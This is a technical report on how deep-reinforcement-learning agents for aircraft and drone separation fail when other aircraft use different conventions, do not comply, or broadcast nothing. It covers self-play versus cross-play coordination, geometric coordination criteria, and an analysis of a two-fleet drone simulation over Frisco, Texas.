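# Learned aircraft conflict resolution when other aircraft do not cooperate or comply

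## How learned agents keep aircraft apart, and what they assume about other aircraft

Aircraft conflict resolution means changing an aircraft's speed, heading or altitude so that it does not pass too close to another. Air traffic controllers do most of this work today. Since 2018, researchers have regularly published attempts to automate part of it with neural networks that learn by trial and error in simulated traffic. *Review of Deep Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Conflict Resolution* (2022) covers this history. Copies of the network being trained usually fly the other simulated aircraft. Real traffic includes gliders that broadcast nothing, aircraft whose crews disobey collision warnings, and delivery drones running another company's software. Anyone who wants to use a learned system in real traffic needs to know how it behaves around such aircraft.

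### The layers of separation

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes three layers that keep aircraft apart. The first is planning, in which airspace design and flight plans separate aircraft before takeoff, for instance by putting eastbound flights at odd altitudes and westbound flights at even ones. The second is tactical separation in the air, where a controller tells crews to climb, turn or slow down, and tries to keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 ft vertically. Near an airfield without a controller, pilots avoid each other by sight. The last layer, collision avoidance, works mostly in the final minute before a possible impact.

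On large airliners, the last layer of protection against collision is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), in wide use since the mid-1990s. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply by radio with identity and altitude, and projects both flight paths forward in straight lines. If the paths come too close, it gives the crew a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb, descend or limit the vertical rate. TCAS picks the advisory using hand-written rules. Its successor family, ACAS X, uses a table of scores that an optimisation program has computed for every possible advisory in every situation the table covers. Two aircraft with such systems also exchange a short message that stops them from choosing the same vertical direction.

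Researchers propose learned agents mainly for tactical separation, with TCAS or ACAS X still in place as a backup. The agents are intended for delivery drones and electric air taxis over cities, where traffic may become too dense for human controllers. They are still research systems, and their results so far come from simulators. In *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks*, Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden (2024) say deployment would first require simulators with communication delays, weather and live traffic data; studies of how the agent interacts with ACAS X; and approval by an industry standards committee. They think the nearest-term use is advising a human controller.

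The AI that entered American air traffic management in 2026 is used for planning. The Federal Aviation Administration's SMART tool combines roughly 200 data streams to help traffic managers anticipate congestion and bad weather, according to *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026). The agency had deployed it nationwide by November, according to *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide* (Broderick, 2026). Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft safely separated, according to the FAA's *SMART One Pager*.

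### One learned agent, one decision

Aziz and Wei (2026) give a recent and fairly typical example in *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*. An air taxi might be flying along a fixed route towards a point where other routes join it. The aircraft whose decision is being discussed is called the ownship, and every other aircraft it may have to avoid is called an intruder.

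Once a second, the ownship's network receives the ownship's airspeed and the difference between that and its intended cruise speed. For each intruder, it also receives the distance to a 500 ft circle that counts as a near mid-air collision, the distance to a 5-nautical-mile protected zone, the bearing, a flag that shows whether the zone is already violated, and the relative velocity along and across the line between the two aircraft. The network is a transformer, the design used in language models, but it processes aircraft instead of words. It can therefore take in any number of intruders and give some more weight than others.

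The agent uses this to choose one of three commands: 5 knots faster, 5 knots slower, or no change. The aircraft can hover, so it may slow to zero, but it may not turn or climb. Relying on speed changes is unusual by the standards of human controllers, who try them last because a cruising airliner can change its speed only slightly. But it suits the tactical layer, since Katz and colleagues report that speed advisories help little in the last minute and may help more when given earlier.

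The simulator then hands back a reward, which depends on the situation:

- With no conflict ahead, the reward is positive and grows as the aircraft nears its desired speed.
- If the present course will break the protected zone within a look-ahead time L, the aircraft pays a penalty proportional to (L − T)/L, where T is the time left until the zone breaks. The penalty is zero at the edge of the look-ahead and full when T reaches zero.
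- Inside the zone it also pays a penalty proportional to (5 − d)/(5 − 0.08), where d is the distance to the nearest intruder in nautical miles and 0.08 is the 500 ft circle in the same unit. At 2.5 miles this stands at about half its maximum.
- A near mid-air collision costs 100 points, and the simulator removes the aircraft involved.

A policy is a rule that turns observations into actions, and Aziz and Wei train one to maximise the average reward over all aircraft. Their simulation is a circle of 30 nautical miles' radius in which two routes cross at a random angle and carry between 1 and 20 aircraft. Every aircraft runs the same network. Eight simulations run in parallel for 4,096 simulated seconds, and the experience of all their aircraft is pooled. A standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, then adjusts the network's weights to make actions that turned out better than expected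 more likely, in steps small enough to keep the learning stable. Every aircraft receives the new weights, and the cycle repeats. Training takes 200 cycles, or about 75 days of simulated traffic.

It works well under its own assumptions. Over 1,000 test episodes, in the training layout and three new ones, its best version averaged 0.002 near mid-air collisions per episode, compared with 0.027 for an older network without the transformer.

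### Where the other aircraft come in

Very little in this set-up mentions the behaviour of intruders, and yet the policy depends on it at several points.

The most important assumption is that every aircraft runs a copy of the same weights. Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026) state this explicitly for small drones in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, where agents with identical dynamics all apply one shared learned policy, each treating itself as the ownship and its neighbours as intruders. The inputs to Aziz and Wei's network include the intruder's position and velocity but nothing that identifies the software or pilot in control. The network therefore has to learn how intruders react from training, where they always reacted as a copy would. Suppose two copies approach a merge and the one slightly behind slows while the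 one ahead speeds up. The same weights produce both manoeuvres, and the reward is just as high whether the arrangement would work with any sensible pilot or only with another copy. Researchers call a test with the training partners self-play and a test with separately trained partners cross-play, and a policy can do well in one and badly in the other.

The policy also needs the intruder's position, which the intruder itself broadcasts by radio. Aziz and Wei assume that the broadcasts are accurate and the communications error-free. Their aircraft use ADS-B, in which an aircraft periodically transmits its own satellite-derived position; small drones use a similar broadcast, Remote ID. Zongo and colleagues drop the assumption of accuracy. City buildings can shift a GPS fix by 10 to 60 m, and an attacker can fake the signal, so they train their drones against worst-case errors in the observed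 positions and get near-zero collision rates with up to 35% of observations corrupted. This makes the drones more robust to position errors, but it helps little with aircraft that do not cooperate or comply, because every drone in the model still transmits some position and flies the same policy.

When Aziz and Wei's network selects "5 knots slower", the simulated aircraft slows immediately, with no pilot who might take a few seconds to react or decline. The older systems do allow for delay: TCAS projects each candidate manoeuvre after a five-second pilot delay, and the ACAS X optimisation includes random pilot delays and random accelerations by the intruder. Instant execution is a fair approximation for a drone whose autopilot executes the network's commands directly, but much less so for an air taxi with someone at the controls.

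Finally, the figure of 0.002 comes from a test in which every aircraft carried the trained policy, so it doesn't measure how the policy performs in other traffic. Brittain and colleagues are an exception because they also varied the share of aircraft that carried the policy and let the rest keep their original speeds and altitudes.

### How the assumption fails

An intruder can depart from the copy in the training world in several ways, and they call for different remedies.

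- It broadcasts nothing. A glider or an ultralight may fly without a transponder, and then a policy that depends on ADS-B has no entry for it at all. Radar, a camera or a pilot's eye has to find it.
- It has no avoidance system. A weekend pilot in a light aircraft may have a working transponder and show up on everyone else's display, with nothing on board that would tell the pilot to climb.
- Its crew ignores or reverses the advisory. A crew that has the other aircraft in sight may decide the warning is unnecessary and carry on level. In the mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, one crew followed a controller's instruction that conflicted with its TCAS advisory.
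- It runs another algorithm. Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, consider two delivery companies, in the position of Google's Wing and Amazon Prime Air, over the same suburb. Each shares one policy across its own drones and keeps it secret from its rival. Airliners face a version of this too, because TCAS will stay in service long after ACAS X arrives.
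- It has no pilot on board, and its performance and rules are different. A survey drone may be unable to climb like an airliner, so the ACAS X versions for uncrewed aircraft ask for lower vertical rates and add turns to the left or right. Software that predicts a climb will be wrong about an aircraft that turns.

One aircraft can fit several of these descriptions. A glider without a transponder usually has no avoidance system either, though its pilot may well see the other aircraft and turn away. It is still useful to separate the cases, because a better sensor can detect the glider but cannot help when a crew descends after being advised to climb. The ordinary cases are not rare. Katz and colleagues put the rate of mid-air collisions in American general aviation, which is mostly private and light aircraft, at about one in 4 million flight hours, or 160 times the rate for jet transports.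 The reasons they give include the lack of collision avoidance equipment, reliance on eyesight and crowded skies near airports.

### What "non-cooperative" means

The literature uses "non-cooperative" in three senses. In aviation generally, cooperative aircraft transmit signals that help others find them, and a non-cooperative aircraft transmits nothing usable. Brittain and colleagues use the word for aircraft that are visible to others but lack their separation policy and simply hold their planned speed and altitude. In game theory, a noncooperative player pursues its own interest. Im, Topcu and Fridovich-Keil (2026) use this third sense in *Noncooperative Coordination for Decentralized Air Traffic Management*, which studies airlines competing for runway slots. They also observe that much of the work on conflict resolution assumes either cooperation or a central authority that can enforce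 its decisions. Results about airlines competing for slots do not carry over to aircraft that transmit nothing, such as a glider with no radio.

From here on, this report uses "non-cooperative" only in the aviation sense, for an aircraft that broadcasts no usable position or identity. An unequipped aircraft has no collision avoidance system, even if it has a transponder. An unresponsive aircraft makes no avoiding manoeuvre, whatever the reason. A non-compliant aircraft receives an advisory and does not fly it, or flies the opposite. Traffic has mixed equipage when its aircraft carry different avoidance systems, or none. The report uses "self-interested" for the players that game theory calls non-cooperative.

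### How researchers count failures

Collisions are too rare to count, so researchers count near mid-air collisions, or NMACs. The classic definition is a pass within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten NMACs would be an actual collision. Counting NMACs also lets a simulator treat aircraft as points.

The NMAC threshold varies between studies. Aziz and Wei use 500 ft (152 m) of horizontal distance alone. Sharifi and colleagues use 100 m, and so does *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026). If two drones pass 120 m apart at the same height, that counts as an NMAC under the 500 ft threshold but not under the 100 m one, so raw counts from different papers are hard to compare.

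A risk ratio helps with this, because it compares a system with its own absence in the same traffic:

risk ratio = probability of an NMAC with the system ÷ probability of an NMAC without it

A risk ratio of 0 means the system prevented every near mid-air collision (NMAC), 1 means it made no difference, and anything above 1 means it increased the number of NMACs. In an invented example, a simulator runs 10,000 encounters with no avoidance system and counts 200 NMACs, then reruns the same encounters with the system on and counts 30. The risk ratio is 30/200, or 0.15.

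Those 30 NMACs can arise in two ways. Suppose 24 were among the original 200 and the system failed to resolve them. The other 6 are induced NMACs, in which the aircraft would have missed each other safely if the system had not caused a manoeuvre. The system has then prevented 176 NMACs and created 6. Another system might leave 10 unresolved and create 20, and it would have the same risk ratio. Induced NMACs are worth counting separately when the intruder is unpredictable, because a manoeuvre that is safe if the intruder holds its altitude may lead straight into the intruder if it moves in the same direction.

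Aziz and Wei's figure of 0.002 NMACs per episode can't be turned into a risk ratio, because they ran no comparison with uncontrolled traffic. TCAS does have such a comparison, which gives some idea of how much depends on the other aircraft. Katz and colleagues cite simulation estimates that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when one of the two aircraft has it, and by about 62 when both have it and both crews respond. These are risk ratios of roughly 0.13 and 0.016, a nearly eightfold difference that comes from the other aircraft's equipment and whether the crews follow their advisories.

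## Why a policy trained with copies of itself can fail with others

A policy may need the other aircraft to choose a compatible direction, to do part of the maneuvering, or both. Training with copies hides these dependencies, because a copy always picks the expected direction and does its share.

### Two conventions that work equally well

Suppose two aircraft are flying straight at each other at the same altitude, one from the east and one from the west. Each has time for one manoeuvre, a climb or a descent, and sees the other's choice too late to change its own.

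| | Western aircraft climbs | Western aircraft descends |
|---|---|---|
| **Eastern aircraft climbs** | unsafe | safe |
| **Eastern aircraft descends** | safe | unsafe |

Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which both players want the same thing and the only difficulty is matching their choices. A shared policy needs some observation that tells the two aircraft apart, such as position. Under an "east-up" convention, the aircraft farther east climbs and the other descends. Under a "west-up" convention, they do the opposite. Two aircraft that follow the same convention always pass safely. But if the eastern aircraft follows east-up and the western one follows west-up, both climb.

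The reward favours neither convention. Suppose that early in training, the initial weights happen to make the eastern aircraft climb 51% of the time. The western aircraft is then safe 51% of the time if it descends and 49% if it climbs, so the learning algorithm makes descending slightly more likely. That makes climbing a better choice for the eastern aircraft, and the policy drifts towards the eastern aircraft climbing and the western one descending. If the eastern aircraft had started by climbing 49% of the time, the policy would have drifted towards the opposite convention. Two companies could train identical networks in identical simulators, end up with opposite conventions, and each see a perfect record in its own tests.

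Now let the two kinds share the sky, as the two delivery fleets that Sharifi and colleagues simulated do. If a share q of aircraft uses east-up and the rest use west-up, a random pair is compatible when both use east-up or both use west-up:

P(compatible) = q² + (1 − q)²

The probability that a pair is compatible is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 at q = 0.9, and 0.5 at q = 0.5, the same as if every aircraft tossed a coin. A minority of 1% makes about 2% of pairs incompatible. Each aircraft in the minority also faces more risk. At q = 0.9, a west-up aircraft meets an incompatible partner nine times in ten, compared with one time in ten for an east-up aircraft.

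The formula assumes that aircraft meet at random, which is wrong if each company's drones mostly stay in their own district. It also assumes that only two aircraft are involved, that each always follows its convention, and that neither can correct a bad first maneuver. If they could correct it, one aircraft might notice that both are climbing and reverse, but the other may reverse at the same moment, leaving them still in conflict.

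The biggest assumption is that the encounter is ambiguous, and many encounters are not. Suppose two aircraft in level flight must pass 500 ft apart vertically, and the ownship is already 200 ft higher. It can climb 300 ft to pass above the intruder, or descend 700 ft through the intruder's altitude to pass below. Almost any sensible reward would favor the climb, so policies from separate training runs should all choose it.

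Even when two aircraft are at different altitudes, their geometry does not always determine which should climb. *A Criteria Standard for Conflict Resolution* (Muñoz, Butler and colleagues, 2010) discusses an aircraft that is slightly higher than the other but descending. In an invented example, it is 100 ft higher, descends at 600 ft per minute, and is 30 seconds from the other aircraft's protected zone. By then it will be 200 ft lower. A rule based on present height would make it climb, and a rule based on projected height would make it descend. Muñoz and colleagues prefer projected height, because descending faster is easier than abruptly turning a descent into a climb. Both rules are reasonable, but if the descending aircraft uses present height and the other uses projected height, both aircraft climb.

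If a is the share of encounters in which the direction is open, the aircraft make incompatible choices in a × 2q(1 − q) of all encounters. At q = 0.9 that is 0.18a, or 0.2% of encounters if a is 1% and 5.4% if a is 30%. The value of a cannot be derived from theory and has to come from recorded traffic or simulation, because it depends on how real aircraft meet, how accurately they know each other's altitude, and how strongly a particular reward favours one direction.

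### Self-play and cross-play

Write J(x, y) for the expected total reward when aircraft 1 follows policy x and aircraft 2 follows policy y. Self-play training looks for a pair of policies (π₁, π₂) that maximises J(π₁, π₂), and the value it reaches is the self-play score. A second, independent run produces another pair, (ρ₁, ρ₂). Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, define the cross-play score as the average over the two ways of mixing the pairs:

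XP = ½ [J(π₁, ρ₂) + J(ρ₁, π₂)]

If a safe pass earns a reward of 1 and an unsafe one earns 0, east-up and west-up each score 1 in self-play and 0 in cross-play with each other. Over many pairs of training runs, half agree by chance, so the average cross-play score is ½. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) uses the same example with robots that swerve left or right to avoid each other. Robots trained in self-play would learn a side at random and crash half the time with robots from other runs.

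Researchers have measured this failure in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 agents by self-play, using four network designs and three random seeds for each. The agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 when playing with copies of themselves and 2.52 when paired with each other. In one pairing, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner understood it as "play your second card".

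The gap can be smaller. When Hu and colleagues added a side task, predicting which cards were playable, the cross-play score rose to 17.65 even though training was still pure self-play. Self-play can therefore produce incompatible conventions but does not always do so, and finding out whether a policy has them requires a cross-play test.

### Training against relabelled partners

Other-play, the remedy that Hu and colleagues propose, uses the symmetries of a problem. A symmetry is a relabelling of states, actions and observations that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. In Hanabi, swapping the card colours is a symmetry. In the head-on encounter, so is swapping up and down, if one ignores the ground and the fact that aircraft descend more easily than they climb. Other-play chooses the policy that maximises

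the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ,

where φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after relabelling. In practice, each agent sees every training episode through its own random relabelling. A convention built on an arbitrary label then earns only what it would earn with a stranger, and training drops it if something better exists.

Hu and colleagues illustrate this failure with a game of ten levers. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, which scores 1 with the training partner but averages about 0.11 with a separately trained partner. Other-play settles on the 0.9 lever because it is the only one with a distinct value. In Hanabi, other-play raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 with almost no loss in self-play, and to 22.07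 when combined with the side task. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

Other-play doesn't help when two aircraft can only climb or descend. Swapping up and down turns a policy in which the eastbound aircraft climbs into one in which the westbound aircraft climbs. Other-play pairs each policy with its opposite half the time, so every possible policy scores ½. The method can help only if there is also a manoeuvre that, like the 0.9 lever, scores slightly less but works whatever the partner does. Slowing down early might be one.

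Treutlein and colleagues found that other-play can still produce policies that fail with each other. In their example, two players each choose one of two levers in each of two rounds. They receive 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, and see each other's first choice before the second round. One good policy is to choose at random, repeat the choice after a match, and choose at random again after a mismatch. Another does the same but switches levers after a match. Either policy earns an average total of ½ when paired with itself. When the two are paired with each other, they always mismatch after a match, so their average total is −½. Other-play rates the two policies equally, and separate training runs can produce either one.

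Treutlein and colleagues address this with a tie-breaking function. Each designer trains several other-play policies, scores them with a fixed function that all the designers share, and keeps the highest-scoring one. With 32 policies to choose from, this brought cross-play performance close to the theoretical best in two toy games. But Treutlein and colleagues also object that designers who can agree on an arbitrary function have made the kind of prior arrangement that the research was meant to do without.

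That objection matters less in aviation, because designers of avoidance systems all mean the same thing by "up" and "right", and a regulator can publish a convention. The visual flight rules already require both pilots to turn right when they meet head-on. Treutlein and colleagues themselves say tie-breaking may be workable where a central authority can recommend the function.

Later work tries to make agents more robust without such an agreement. In *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022) build the symmetry into the network by averaging its output over relabelled versions of the input. This raised Hanabi cross-play scores only modestly, from 15.32 to 16.08.

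*Expected Return Symmetries* widens the set of relabellings to include any that turns well-trained policies into others that score equally well, even if it changes the rules of the game. The agents discover these relabellings through play. With the same training algorithm for all methods, the average cross-play score in Hanabi was 4.02 for self-play, 8.61 for other-play and 21.64 for the new method. The results were weaker in Overcooked V2, a cooking game, where the cross-play score rose from 6.7 to 15.8 but the self-play score, which measures performance with familiar partners, fell from 162 to 28.

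The 2025 method also fails in the game with two levers, as Muglich and colleagues acknowledge, because no relabelling of the levers turns "repeat" into "switch". It works with three levers because players who choose different levers can both move to the unused one. An aircraft's choice between up and down is more like the two-lever game. But inertia gives aircraft an advantage over the lever players. An aircraft that has begun to climb loses time by reversing, so continuing is usually the better choice.

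### Partners with a fixed convention

All these methods assume that the partner was also designed to work with unfamiliar agents. Hammond, Craggs and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, object that the resulting agents avoid specialised conventions and fail with partners that use them. An avoidance system already in service uses such conventions and will not change them to suit a new agent.

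Hammond and colleagues instead train an agent to respond as well as possible to a collection of existing partners, and they add flipped versions of each partner's convention to the collection. They tested this in a two-round game with ten levers, using training partners that each always pulled one of five levers. An agent trained without the flips scored 1.2 with those partners but 0.6 when the test covered all ten levers, because it had never learned to follow a partner to the other five. An agent trained with the flips scored 1.1 in both tests. In Hanabi, with six training partners, flipping raised the score with unfamiliar partners from 13.09 to 15.40. It lowered the score with one group of partners that depended on colour hints, which the agent had learned to avoid during the flipped training.

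In the lever game, the agent has a whole round to see what its partner does. An ownship can similarly watch whether the intruder starts to climb, but this helps only if there is time left to respond. Without such a clue, its best option is to follow the majority convention. At q = 0.9, it would then be compatible with 90% of the aircraft it meets, and no amount of training would make it compatible with the other 10%.

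### Relying on the other aircraft to do its share

An intruder can follow the right convention and still leave the ownship in trouble by doing less than the ownship counted on. Suppose again that two aircraft at the same altitude must pass 500 ft apart vertically. Under a shared plan, each moves 300 ft in opposite directions. Under a solo plan, the ownship moves 600 ft. The vertical separation then depends on the intruder:

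| Intruder's behaviour | Shared plan: ownship moves 300 ft | Solo plan: ownship moves 600 ft |
|---|---|---|
| Complies and moves 300 ft away | 600 ft | 900 ft |
| Does nothing | 300 ft | 600 ft |
| Moves 300 ft the wrong way | 0 ft | 300 ft |

Let c, n and w be the probabilities that the intruder complies, does nothing or moves the wrong way. The shared plan achieves 500 ft of separation with probability c and the solo plan with probability c + n, so the solo plan is never worse on separation alone. The advantage of the shared plan is that the ownship moves only 300 ft instead of 600 ft, which takes about 12 seconds instead of 24 at 1,500 ft per minute. A larger manoeuvre also disturbs the flight more and may bring the ownship into the path of a third aircraft.

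Call the extra cost of the larger manoeuvre K and the loss from passing closer than 500 ft L. The solo plan saves nL on average and costs K more, so it is better when

n > K / L

The choice between the plans depends on n, the chance that the intruder does nothing. Suppose that one in five non-complying intruders moves the wrong way and the rest do nothing. Then n = 0.8(1 − c), where c is the compliance rate, and the solo plan is better when c < 1 − K/(0.8L). If the penalty for the extra manoeuvre, K, is 2% of the penalty for a failure, L, the ownship should fly the solo plan unless compliance exceeds 97.5%. If K is 40% of L, the threshold drops to 50%. This calculation treats a pass at 0 ft and one at 300 ft as equally bad. Weighting them by severity would favour the solo plan further, because that plan leaves 300 ft of separation even when the intruder moves the wrong way.

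In self-play, every intruder complies, so c = 1 and n = 0. The shared plan then scores better whenever the larger manoeuvre carries any penalty, so training does not reward the policy for keeping a margin in case an intruder does nothing. Better optimisation makes this problem worse, because it reduces each aircraft's move towards 250 ft, the minimum that works when both comply.

*State-Based Implicit Coordination and Applications* (Narkawicz and Muñoz, 2011) gives a parallel in the horizontal plane. One aircraft is overtaking another 10 nautical miles ahead, and they must stay 5 miles apart. The algorithm has a setting for how much of the necessary change in relative course each aircraft makes. When it is set to the full change, the aircraft pass 5.00 miles apart if one manoeuvres and 6.85 if both do. When it is set to half, they pass 3.53 miles apart if one manoeuvres and only 4.07 if both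 do. In this case, two half changes produce less than the full change because turning changes the relative speed as well as the direction.

Separate tests are needed to find out whether a policy depends on the other aircraft to help avoid a conflict and whether its convention for choosing a direction is incompatible with the other aircraft's. Testing with an intruder that flies straight on reveals dependence on help, but not an incompatible convention, because the intruder never chooses a direction. A separately trained partner can be used to test for incompatible conventions, although the policy's dependence on help will be hidden if the partner manoeuvres enough to make up for it.

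### Agreeing on a condition instead of an algorithm

Designers can deal with both problems by meeting a common geometric condition, called a criterion, whatever algorithms they use. Muñoz and colleagues at NASA propose this as an international standard. For TCAS, by contrast, a committee spent years agreeing on one algorithm. Aircraft that meet the criterion coordinate implicitly, meaning that they reach compatible choices without exchanging intentions, using only the positions and velocities that ADS-B broadcasts. Engineers have also tested implicit coordination with ACAS X.

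For horizontal manoeuvres, let s be the ownship's position relative to the intruder and D the required separation. Let v′ be the relative velocity that would result if the ownship manoeuvred and the intruder kept its present velocity. The criterion is

s · v′ ≥ R ε det(s, v′), where R = √(s² − D²) / D

The dot product on the left measures how fast the aircraft are moving apart along the line between them, and the determinant on the right measures how fast they are moving past each other sideways. The direction parameter ε is +1 or −1 and determines the side on which the ownship passes. When the two sides are equal, the ownship grazes the circle of radius D around the intruder. The ownship can check this condition without knowing what the intruder will do next.

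Narkawicz and Muñoz supply the theory behind two guarantees. There is no conflict if one aircraft meets the criterion and the other flies straight on. There is also no conflict if both aircraft manoeuvre, meet the criterion and use the same sign ε. The criterion for vertical manoeuvres is similar, but the aircraft use opposite signs, one for up and one for down.

The proof for two manoeuvring aircraft uses the fact that the relative velocity after both manoeuvres equals the relative velocity after the ownship's manoeuvre alone, plus the relative velocity after the intruder's manoeuvre alone, minus the original relative velocity. Velocities that lead to conflict form a cone pointing at the protected circle, so the sum of any two also leads to conflict. The criterion is met by velocities in a half-plane, which also contains the sum of any two of its members. If the joint manoeuvre led to conflict,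 adding the original velocity, which also led to conflict, would give a third conflicting velocity. But this third velocity is the sum of the two single-manoeuvre velocities, which both meet the criterion, so it must be free of conflict. This contradiction shows that the joint manoeuvre cannot lead to conflict. Narkawicz and Muñoz checked the proofs by computer.

Their general theorem also covers pairs of different algorithms. If two criteria are coordinated with each other, any algorithm that satisfies one is coordinated with any algorithm that satisfies the other. An algorithm's safest partner is not always a copy of itself. Narkawicz and Muñoz proved that two aircraft using the Modified Voltage Potential algorithm, which pushes aircraft apart somewhat as electric charges repel each other, can pass less than 4.85 miles apart when 5 are required. The aircraft keep the full distance if one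 of them instead uses either of two other algorithms that make the whole avoiding turn themselves, provided that it chooses the matching side.

The criterion removes misplaced reliance because each aircraft's manoeuvre must be sufficient by itself. In the 500 ft example, a 600 ft move would qualify but a 300 ft move would not. The aircraft still need a convention for direction. The vertical rule must assign them opposite directions, and both "the higher aircraft goes up" and "the higher aircraft goes down" meet that requirement. For aircraft at equal height, Muñoz and colleagues suggest comparing their positions along a fixed horizontal axis, which is effectively the east-up convention. They consider the choice of direction rule at least as important as the criterion.

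The guarantees assume error-free data, exact arithmetic, instantaneous manoeuvres and only two aircraft in conflict. Even a slightly old position report can break the direction rule. Suppose the ownship climbs at 1,500 ft per minute through the intruder's altitude and is now 20 ft above it. The latest report the intruder has received is two seconds old and puts the ownship 30 ft below the intruder. According to its own data, each aircraft is the higher one, so both go up. In *The Search for Effective Algorithms for Recovery from Loss of Separation*, Butler, Hagen and colleagues found in experiments that assuming perfect, identical data and instant manoeuvres was adequate while aircraft were far from losing separation, but not at close quarters. Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle, in *Coordination Logic for Repulsive Resolution Maneuvers*, state that a later direction rule modelled on TCAS also guarantees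 compatible directions only when computations and information are perfectly reliable.

A criterion could in principle make a learned policy compatible with others. Muñoz and colleagues suggest using it to filter the manoeuvres an algorithm generates, so that the aircraft may fly only those that meet it. This works only if at least one manoeuvre qualifies, but the 5-knot speed steps of Aziz and Wei's agent will often be too small to resolve a conflict.

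The guarantees also hold only if the intruder keeps its present velocity or follows the criterion. They therefore cover a glider that flies straight on, as long as the ownship can detect it, but not a crew that descends when it should climb. In the 500 ft example, such a crew leaves only 300 ft of separation even after the ownship has made the whole manoeuvre.

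## Simulations in which learned agents meet a different policy

Theory predicts trouble when separately trained policies first meet, but aircraft simulations have hardly tested this. In the few that mix policies, the learned one has usually trained alongside the others first. Two delivery companies can train their policies jointly, over thousands of simulated flights, even if they keep their weights and data secret from each other. In a first meeting, each company freezes its policy before it encounters the other's. A company would face this on its first day in a city where a rival already flies.

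### Two delivery fleets over Frisco

In May 2026, Sharifi and colleagues published the fullest experiment so far. In the open-source simulator BlueSky, two companies each fly ten delivery drones over Frisco, Texas, a suburb of Dallas. Four fixed routes, each about 10.3 km long, run from shops to residential areas. The routes merge in pairs at two points, and the two merged streams then cross. Company A flies one route into each merge and Company B flies the other. Five drones set off on each route within 50 seconds.

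Every three seconds a drone accelerates, holds its speed or brakes. It cannot turn or climb. A pass closer than 100 m counts as a near mid-air collision (NMAC), which carries a 1-point penalty and removes both drones from the simulation. Between 100 and 500 m, the penalty at each step grows from zero to 0.1 as the distance shrinks.

Each company trains its own network on its own drones' experience. Training lasts 2,500 episodes of about 12 simulated minutes each. Sharifi and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds and then ran 300 evaluation episodes. In some runs, both companies fly the same type of drone, with the speed and acceleration of Google Wing's Hummingbird. In others, Company B flies a drone modelled on Amazon's MK30, with a top speed of 30 m/s instead of 45 m/s and a detection range of 750 m instead of 1,000 m.

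They also wrote a rule-based policy, which chooses a speed change using if-then rules about nearby drones on the same, merging and crossing routes. The table gives the average number of NMACs per episode for each combination.

| Company A and Company B | Unequal drones | Equal drones |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based and rule-based | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Learned and learned | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Learned and rule-based | 0.006 | 0.14 |

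The lowest figure, 0.006 NMACs per episode, is based on very few events. It amounts to about two NMACs in 300 episodes, or nine in 1,500 if each of the five seeds had its own 300. Even so, the rate is far below that of two learned policies, which would produce 66 NMACs in 300 episodes.

Comparisons between the two columns are less reliable, because the two sets of runs may have counted NMACs differently. Each NMAC removes two of the 20 drones, so with unequal drones, 0.22 NMACs should leave 19.56 to finish, close to the published 19.55. With equal drones, 0.30 NMACs should leave 19.40, but the published figure is 19.79. The three combinations rank in the same order in both columns, whether by NMACs or by completed missions.

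### What joint training can show

Sharifi and colleagues conclude that two fleets with separate learned policies can reach an equilibrium that keeps their aircraft apart. At an equilibrium, neither fleet can increase its reward by changing only its own policy. They base this conclusion on two results: both fleets' rewards levelled off after about 1,200 episodes, and near mid-air collisions became rare. A direct test would be to freeze one fleet's policy, retrain the other's, and check whether the retrained fleet's reward rises.

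This kind of training would be expected to produce good results. The two networks have separate weights, but they train together in the same simulation, so they can converge on a compatible convention, just as a single shared network does. A learned policy that trains with the rule-based one has an even easier task, because the rules never change. In both cases, the evaluation pairs the policy with the same partner it adapted to during training.

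With equal drones, 0.26 of the 0.30 NMACs between learned policies involved one drone from each company. That looks like a sign that the two policies coordinate badly, but the routes could produce the same pattern by themselves. Twenty drones make 190 possible pairs:

- 50 pairs approach a merge from different routes, and every one of them has one drone from each company.
- 100 pairs cross at the intersection, and half of them have one drone from each company.
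- 40 pairs follow the same route, and both drones belong to the same company.

In the equal-drone runs with two learned policies, all the NMACs happened at the merges, where drones arriving from different routes always belong to different companies. None happened at the intersection, although half the crossing pairs there are also from different companies. The two rule-based fleets, which follow identical rules, had 0.30 NMACs between companies, slightly more than the learned pair, though some of those may have happened at the intersection, where these fleets had 0.24 NMACs in all. The learned fleets' NMACs may therefore come from the layout of the merges and have little to do with the separate policies.

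No control run puts a single learned policy on all 20 drones, which would show how much of the danger comes from keeping the policies separate. If such a run also gave about 0.26 NMACs between the two groups of routes, the separation would have added no danger, but if it gave 0.05, the separation would account for most of it.

The unequal-drone runs are harder to interpret because the text and the table disagree. According to the text, most of the remaining NMACs between the two learned policies were at the merges, but in the table all 0.22 were at the intersection. The text's description matches the equal-drone column, so it may refer to the wrong runs. The table's figures are also plausible, since the two rule-based fleets had all their NMACs at the intersection when the drones were unequal, perhaps because the faster drones had pulled ahead before the merges.

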